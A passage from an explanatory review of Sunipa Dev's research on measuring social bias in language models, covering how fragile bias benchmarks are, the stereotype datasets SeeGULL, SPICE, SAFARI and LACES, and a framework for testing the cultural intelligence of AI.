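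The researchers also asked people what they would prefer. Of 104 respondents, 59 thought a character's transition should be the explicit focus in less than half of creative writing about trans and non-binary people, and only five chose more than half. Developers can learn from such answers what to aim for as well as what to avoid, though only for English and the United States. Ungless and colleagues tried the taxonomy on five models and seven behaviours, but call this a "toy example" that can't support conclusions about the models.

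### Rewording a bias test

Using any of these tests means assuming that its score mainly reflects bias and not some accident of wording. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) checked this assumption for two benchmarks. Dev's Outstanding Paper Award was for this paper, which appeared at ACL in 2023.

The first benchmark, Winogender, measures whether a coreference system changes its answer when "he" becomes "she". In one test sentence, an engineer informs a client that he must make "all future payments on time". The team added a clause to such sentences, for example changing "the client" to "the client, who just returned from the beach". They also tried synonyms, such as "upcoming" for "future". Neither change affects whom the pronoun refers to. The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs in which the answer changed with the pronoun, so a higher number means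 more measured bias.

| Wording | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA (small) | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.83 | 5.83 | 9.16 |
| Clause added after "client" or its equivalent | 10.33 | 8.00 | 8.83 |
| Synonyms | 7.92 | 7.50 | 12.08 |

The added clause nearly doubled SpanBERT's score, so SpanBERT now looked more biased than Longformer instead of less. Winogender's small size probably contributes to this. Its 720 sentences include versions with "he", "she" and "they", which leaves 240 pairs to compare, and SpanBERT's original 5.83% is 14 of them.

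The second benchmark, BiasNLI, is the inference test that Dev helped to create at Utah. Selvam and colleagues counted how often a model gave the correct answer, "neutral". They changed sentences such as "The doctor bought a bagel" to "The doctor did not buy a bagel", which shouldn't affect whether a model associates the doctor with a particular gender. The share of neutral answers fell from 41.64% to 13.40% for a model that used ELMo, but rose from 15.25% to 20.04% for one based on RoBERTa, which reversed their ranking. The paper describes the ELMo result as a large drop in bias. By its own scoring rule, fewer neutral answers mean more bias, so either this description or the label in its table of results is wrong, though the ranking is reversed in both cases.

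Resampling had a similar effect. The team repeatedly drew a random tenth of the occupations and recalculated the scores. The score ranges for three of the five models overlapped so much that the models' ranking depended on which occupations were in the sample. Larger samples reduced the variation.

This weakens some of the Utah findings more than others. The starting scores of GloVe, ELMo and BERT were close together, so they are little help in judging which was most biased. Comparisons of one model before and after debiasing are more reliable, because both runs use the same sentences and any effect of wording may partly cancel out. It may not cancel fully, since the same rewording affected different models in opposite ways. OSCaR's lead of 1.8 points over linear projection on neutral pairs in GloVe is therefore weak evidence, but its much larger gain with RoBERTa is harder to dismiss. Selvam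 and colleagues didn't rerun the debiasing methods on reworded sentences, which would test this directly. They recommend using more varied sentences and reporting a range of uncertainty instead of a single score.

A related problem is that the result of a misgendering test can depend on how it is run. In *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues compared two ways of running the same items, including those from MISGENDERED. One method checked which pronoun a model assigned the highest probability, and the other let the model continue the text and recorded the first pronoun it wrote. Across six models, the two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% for "xe". When the researchers read 2,400 of the continuations, they also found models avoiding pronouns or adding unneeded gendered words, which the automatic check misses. Subramonian and co-author Chang had both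 worked on the 2021 survey.

### Harms, measures and Hindi

Even a stable score is of limited use if nobody has stated which harm it measures. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a framework of harms and a set of questions for people who design bias measures. It applies the framework to existing measures that examine a model's internal representations, such as WEAT, and to others that examine its performance on a task, such as BiasNLI. The aim is to match each measure to a particular harm and document what it covers.

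Most of these measures were designed for English and for Western societies. In *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations*, Malik, Dev and colleagues (2022) studied biases about caste and religion in Hindi and found that the biases in a language's representations depend on the history and culture of the region where people speak it. Even gender bias shows up in different words. Hindi verbs and many adjectives change with gender, so a translated English list of words like "he" and "she" would miss much of it. Chang and two other co-authors had also worked on the framework. Dev's later research on India was with colleagues at Google.

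## Google Research: stereotype datasets and cultural evaluation

The Hindi study was an early step away from Western settings, and non-Western settings became Dev's main subject at Google. She has worked on them mostly with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, who had earlier used language technology to study workplace incivility and racial disparities in policing. An undated Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, describes him as co-leader of Google Research's Technology, AI, Society and Culture team. Dev was also on the team, at least in April 2023. Wilcox (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, thanks both as team members who helped write a statement of the team's aims, which calls communities "experts in their context".

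### Fairness in India

Both also worked with many others on the 2022 paper describing PaLM, a large language model from Google. Their collaboration on bias began with a paper about India. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) argued that tests designed for the West miss divisions such as caste and region, and can also give wrong results for familiar ones such as gender. They compared two language models by counting the words that each associated with male or female names. MuRIL, which Google had trained on more Indian text, seemed less biased than a multilingual version of BERT when tested with 300 American names, but tests with Indian names showed that it had learned more gender stereotypes.

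They then built a small stereotype dataset by pairing Indian identities with words for topics such as jobs, behaviour and food, and keeping the pairs that appeared together in a sentence of Indian news or magazine text. Three annotators judged each pair, and three more judged it if at least two of the first three called it a stereotype. Of 2,556 pairs about regional groups, 473 received at least one stereotype vote, but only 15 received three or more. Of 1,296 pairs about religion, 604 received at least one and 52 received three or more.

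Bhatt and colleagues also tried to collect stereotypes about caste and gender identity, but the results were unreliable, possibly because the six annotators didn't know those groups well enough. The annotators also couldn't label any stereotype that was missing from the word lists. Dev and Prabhakaran later addressed the gaps in the word lists with language models, and both problems by asking many more people.

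### SeeGULL

Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023), in *SeeGULL*, used language models to propose stereotypes and people to check them. Dev was the last-named author. They worked in four steps:

1. They chose 100 known pairs of a nationality and an attribute as seeds, plus 22 seeds for US states and 60 for Indian states.
2. They showed two seeds at a time to PaLM, GPT-3 and a third model, T0, and had the models produce similar pairs. They used every combination of two seeds in both orders, five times each, which comes to 49,500 prompts for the 100 nationality seeds. After removing duplicates they had 80,977 candidates.
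3. They ranked the candidates by how distinctive each attribute was for its country.
4. They took about 1,000 top candidates from each of eight world regions and gave each to three annotators living in that region. The annotators said whether the belief was common in society, whatever they thought of it themselves.

The ranking in the third step adapts a formula from search engines:

salience = tf(attribute, country) × idf(attribute, region)

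The first term measures how often the models gave the attribute for that country. The second is larger when the attribute is rare elsewhere in the region. If the models called almost every European nationality "friendly" but only the Swiss "punctual", then "punctual" would rank higher for Switzerland, even if both came up equally often for the Swiss.

Of the 7,750 pairs that at least one annotator marked as stereotypes, all three annotators agreed on only 1,171 (15%). A single vote is a weak standard, since 904 of roughly 1,000 candidates in East Asia met it. Requiring all three to agree is very strict, because the 89 annotators lived in 16 countries and often had to judge beliefs about a nationality other than their own. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects a lack of knowledge rather than real disagreement.

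Some of it may also be noise. If three annotators answered by tossing coins, all three would say yes to one in seven of the pairs that got at least one yes, which is close to the actual proportion. But only 57% of those pairs would get two or more votes. In sub-Saharan Africa, 82% did (739 of 899), so chance can't explain the labels there. Jha and colleagues published the individual labels instead of a majority vote, so users can set their own threshold. One vote might be enough for a developer who wants to catch as many harmful outputs as possible, but more are needed to claim that a belief is widespread.

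The paper gives 7,750 as the total for nationalities, which is slightly puzzling because its counts for five regions add up to 4,054, and the other three, at 1,000 candidates each, could add at most 3,000. Perhaps the total includes some pairs about US or Indian states.

The team also surveyed people from seven of the regions who were living in North America. Two of the three South Asian annotators in North America recognised "Nepalese, mountaineers" as a stereotype, but none of the three in South Asia did. For each of the seven regions, at least 10% of the stereotypes were common only among the annotators in North America.

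The original SeeGULL is written in English and covers the people of 178 countries, most of which are not English-speaking. MIT Technology Review's profile, *Sunipa Dev*, mistakenly says that the data include examples from "178 English-speaking countries".

### Reusing the Utah test

Jha and colleagues criticise tests that fill sentence templates with words, citing Dev's own 2020 inference test as an example. They argue that it is unclear what "bias" such tests measure, because they can't distinguish stereotypes from accidental associations. For example, a model might link a nationality to an adjective that nobody associates with it.

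SeeGULL still used the 2020 test, but filled its templates with nationality and attribute pairs that annotators had confirmed as stereotypes, such as "Italian, seductive", and, for comparison, with nationalities and random attributes. ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT, wrongly predicted entailment for 3.5% of the random sentence pairs and 21.5% of the stereotype pairs. ELMo did so for 36.0% and 42.7%, so most of its errors were unrelated to known stereotypes. This supports the criticism of the older test, which had no random baseline.

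Tests with SeeGULL also found more errors than tests with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two earlier datasets built mainly from American views. The paper reports at least twice as many errors worldwide, but only the ELECTRA figures support that. For ELMo, the error rate was 42.7% with SeeGULL and 38.3% with StereoSet.

### Asking communities

In *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people in India to write down stereotypes they knew, because annotators who check a list can only accept or reject what is on it. Local coordinators sent the survey to students at public universities in four parts of the country, half of them in cities and half in suburban areas. The team chose public universities because their admission quotas bring in students from different castes and backgrounds. Each student supplied five to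 15 stereotypes and received 1,000 rupees.

The 655 valid responses produced SPICE, a dataset of more than 2,000 stereotypes. It contains about 500 identity terms that the two earlier datasets lacked, including combinations such as "Brahmin women". Some beliefs were very local. For example, only students in suburban southern India associated the Mangala caste with barbers.

SPICE also exposed a gap in SeeGULL's offensiveness ratings, which came from annotators in North America. Only 217 of SPICE's roughly 1,400 attributes had a rating. Several Indian slurs had none, so the ratings would miss some of the most offensive entries.

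The survey's sample was also narrow. More than nine in ten participants were aged 18 to 24, all participants wrote in English, and the survey did not cover the north-east, whose people face particular discrimination in India. Dev and colleagues recommend using community surveys alongside model-generated lists, and Jha and colleagues also say that SeeGULL does not replace work with communities.

Later projects adapted the method to local conditions. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa by telephone. Internet access is limited in parts of these countries, many keyboards lack the letters of local languages, and much cultural knowledge is passed on by word of mouth. Two local organisations, Mantaray Africa and RAIN Africa, recruited participants from 56 ethnic groups, and Mantaray's moderators spoke to them in their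 preferred languages.

SAFARI has 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 African languages (counting Afrikaans), but most of the African-language entries were translated back from English. Except in Swahili, moderators took notes in English because they often couldn't write the language they were speaking, and linguists translated the notes afterwards. Moderators noticed that stereotypes tended to sound less offensive in English, so some of the original force was probably lost.

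*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in an ACL collection in 2026, describes a method that let participants build on one another's answers. Each participant saw a nationality and an attribute, rated how well known the association was in their region, and could add a new attribute or nationality. The software then showed the additions to others, favouring pairs about a participant's own country or its neighbours and pairs with few ratings. The team collected data at the Khipu meeting in Chile and in an online hackathon.

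| Dataset | Source of the stereotypes | People | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeGULL | Language models, with human checks | 89 annotators in 16 countries | 7,750 |
| SPICE | Students in India | 655 | Over 2,000 |
| SAFARI | Telephone interviews in four African countries | 410 | 3,534 in English |
| LACES | Participants from 15 countries, mainly in Latin America | 83 | 4,789 |

These sizes aren't directly comparable. SeeGULL included a model's suggestion only if at least one annotator confirmed it, whereas SPICE required only one participant to suggest a stereotype. In LACES, only 1,266 pairs had two or more ratings. LACES also uses "stereotype" loosely. Its largest category is food, with 792 pairs such as Chile and piscola, a local drink. Geography, buildings and landmarks account for 609 more. Only 1,109 pairs, under a quarter, are in the three categories for positive, negative and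 neutral traits.

The community datasets seem to reach material that the models didn't generate. SAFARI's Swahili part shares only four identity terms with the Swahili part of SeeGULL's multilingual successor and adds 168 new ones. By a measure of similarity in meaning, 29.7% of the attributes in LACES had no close match in five other datasets, compared with 19.6% for SeeGULL. But people also filter what they report. When LACES participants rated how well known attributes of their own country were, positive ones averaged 4.27 out of 5 and negative ones 3.51.

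### What newer models do with these stereotypes

Verma and colleagues tested six commercial models using SAFARI and the 2020 inference test. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the three newest models endorsed a stereotype, first in English and then in the local language.

| Country and language | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Swahili | 28.5 / 26.9 | 22.0 / 17.0 | 36.2 / 38.8 |
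| Ghana, Akan | 14.1 / 29.5 | 9.3 / 19.5 | 21.4 / 34.4 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 15.8 / 30.2 | 7.8 / 16.8 | 18.7 / 30.7 |
| South Africa, Zulu | 12.1 / 17.8 | 4.5 / 4.2 | 16.0 / 18.6 |

In Verma and colleagues' results, the endorsement rate was higher in the local language than in English in 17 of 24 comparisons across six models and four countries, and five of the seven exceptions were in Kenya. They nonetheless stress that endorsement was often higher in English, and suggest that the models handle the local languages too poorly to produce meaningful answers. The results also lack a baseline of random pairs like the one in the SeeGULL paper, so it is hard to say how much of a score of 36% reflects stereotypes about Kenyan groups and how much reflects a general tendency to draw conclusions. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

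A different problem with LACES is that its bias score counts factual associations, such as linking the drink piscola to Chile, as bias. Ivetta and colleagues asked models which country goes with an attribute and counted "unknown" as the unbiased answer. GPT-5.2 had a bias score of 0.41 on LACES but 0.12 on SeeGULL, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.52 and 0.20. The team concludes that existing safeguards don't cover regional stereotypes well. That may be true, but separate scores for personal traits would make the result easier to interpret.

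Two other projects extended SeeGULL. In *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) repeated the method in 20 languages and collected 25,861 stereotypes, with annotators in 23 countries. Stereotypes differed even between countries that share a language. Annotators in Brazil and Portugal judged the same 1,138 Portuguese pairs, and at least two annotators recognised 74.6% of them in Brazil but only 45.4% in Portugal. *ViSAGe*, a 2024 image study listed on Dev's ACL Anthology page, covers 135 nationalities. Stereotypical attributes were three times as likely as other attributes to appear in generated pictures of a nationality. Even prompts that mentioned no attribute tended to produce stereotypical images, especially for people from the Global South.

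### Cultural knowledge and web search

To serve people in different cultures, a model needs information about those cultures as well as a way to avoid stereotypes. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking up information would help by comparing a model's unaided answers with its answers after it received text from a web search or from a collection of about 468,000 short cultural texts. Only a small Gemini 1.5 model could use the web search in their set-up.

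Search improved Gemini's results on multiple-choice questions about everyday life and social norms. When asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini without search chose Real Madrid from a list that included "coffee". With search it chose "coffee", which is correct because Ethiopian Coffee is a football club. Search raised its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%.

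Search made Gemini do worse on stereotype questions. Each question described a person with one adjective, such as "exciting", and offered four nationalities or a question mark for "unsure", which was the only answer counted as correct. With search, Gemini picked the stereotypical nationality much more often. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that text from the web can make stereotypes look like facts. Another possibility is that having search results makes a model less likely to answer "unsure", regardless of their content.

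The third test was to write stories, for example about a guest who brings a suitable gift to dinner. Ninety evaluators, nine from each of ten countries, rated how culturally informed the stories were on a scale from 0 to 4. Neither kind of lookup made a significant difference (p = 0.827). The study was large enough to detect a moderate effect, so search probably didn't help much, though a small benefit is possible. With search, Gemini sometimes summarised a topic instead of telling a story, and evaluators marked it down for that. The team concluded that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it.

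### The cultural intelligence framework

Dev and Prabhakaran's 2026 paper, *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, builds this distinction into a plan for testing models. Dev and colleagues divide cultural intelligence into three abilities, which the question "Are chips usually served hot or cold?" can illustrate:

- **Sensing** is noticing that the answer depends on culture. The chemical symbol for gold is the same everywhere, but the meaning of "chips" is not.
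- **Scoping** is working out which culture the user has in mind. A British spelling or an earlier message might settle it, but this question alone leaves it open.
- **Fluency** is giving a suitable answer. Here the model should explain that American chips are a cold snack and British chips are hot fries.

Fluency has three parts: accurate knowledge, a fair picture of the variety within and between cultures, and the right tone and manners. The second part includes avoiding stereotypes. Researchers can check knowledge against reference sources, but the other two parts often need human judges from the culture concerned.

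The paper describes what to measure, gives sample questions and discusses how to collect the data, but it reports no scores for any model. It is therefore too early to say whether the three abilities can be measured separately or whether a better score would mean happier users. Dev and colleagues warn that people may mistake a high score for a guarantee of safety, and that rewarding models for following a society's dominant norms can work against people trying to change those norms.

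Some of the recommended answers come close to stereotypes themselves. For a user who wants to disagree with their boss, the recommended response is to ask about the context, then advise open debate in a Dutch setting and an indirect approach in a Japanese one. Many Dutch and Japanese offices presumably don't fit that description. A test based on such answers could reward the kind of generalisation SeeGULL is meant to detect.

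### Public statements and Google's use of SeeGULL

Dev's public comments mostly concern who should find and fix these problems. In 2022 she told Catahan that users can help by reporting harmful output as a bug or by joining workshops and public discussions, but that "the onus can't only be on the user". She said researchers and engineers share the responsibility and should collaborate with users to learn what to improve. Her work at the time included asking people in India about the biases common in their society, probably for the project that became SPICE.

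By 2025 she was putting more emphasis on access. She told MIT Technology Review that AI "has to be globally intelligent", not only in some contexts. According to the magazine's profile, she hopes that within five years 90% of the speakers of the world's major languages will have AI that is coherent, relevant, safe and beneficial, and that nearly everyone eventually will.

The same profile, *Sunipa Dev*, says that Google already uses the SeeGULL datasets to evaluate how well its language models avoid harmful stereotypes. The magazine cites no Google document or spokesperson for this, and doesn't say which models Google tests or how it uses the results. The published tests are research experiments. In one, Bhutani and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 2 endorsed stereotypes in 61.3% of multilingual questions, the highest rate of the four models tested.
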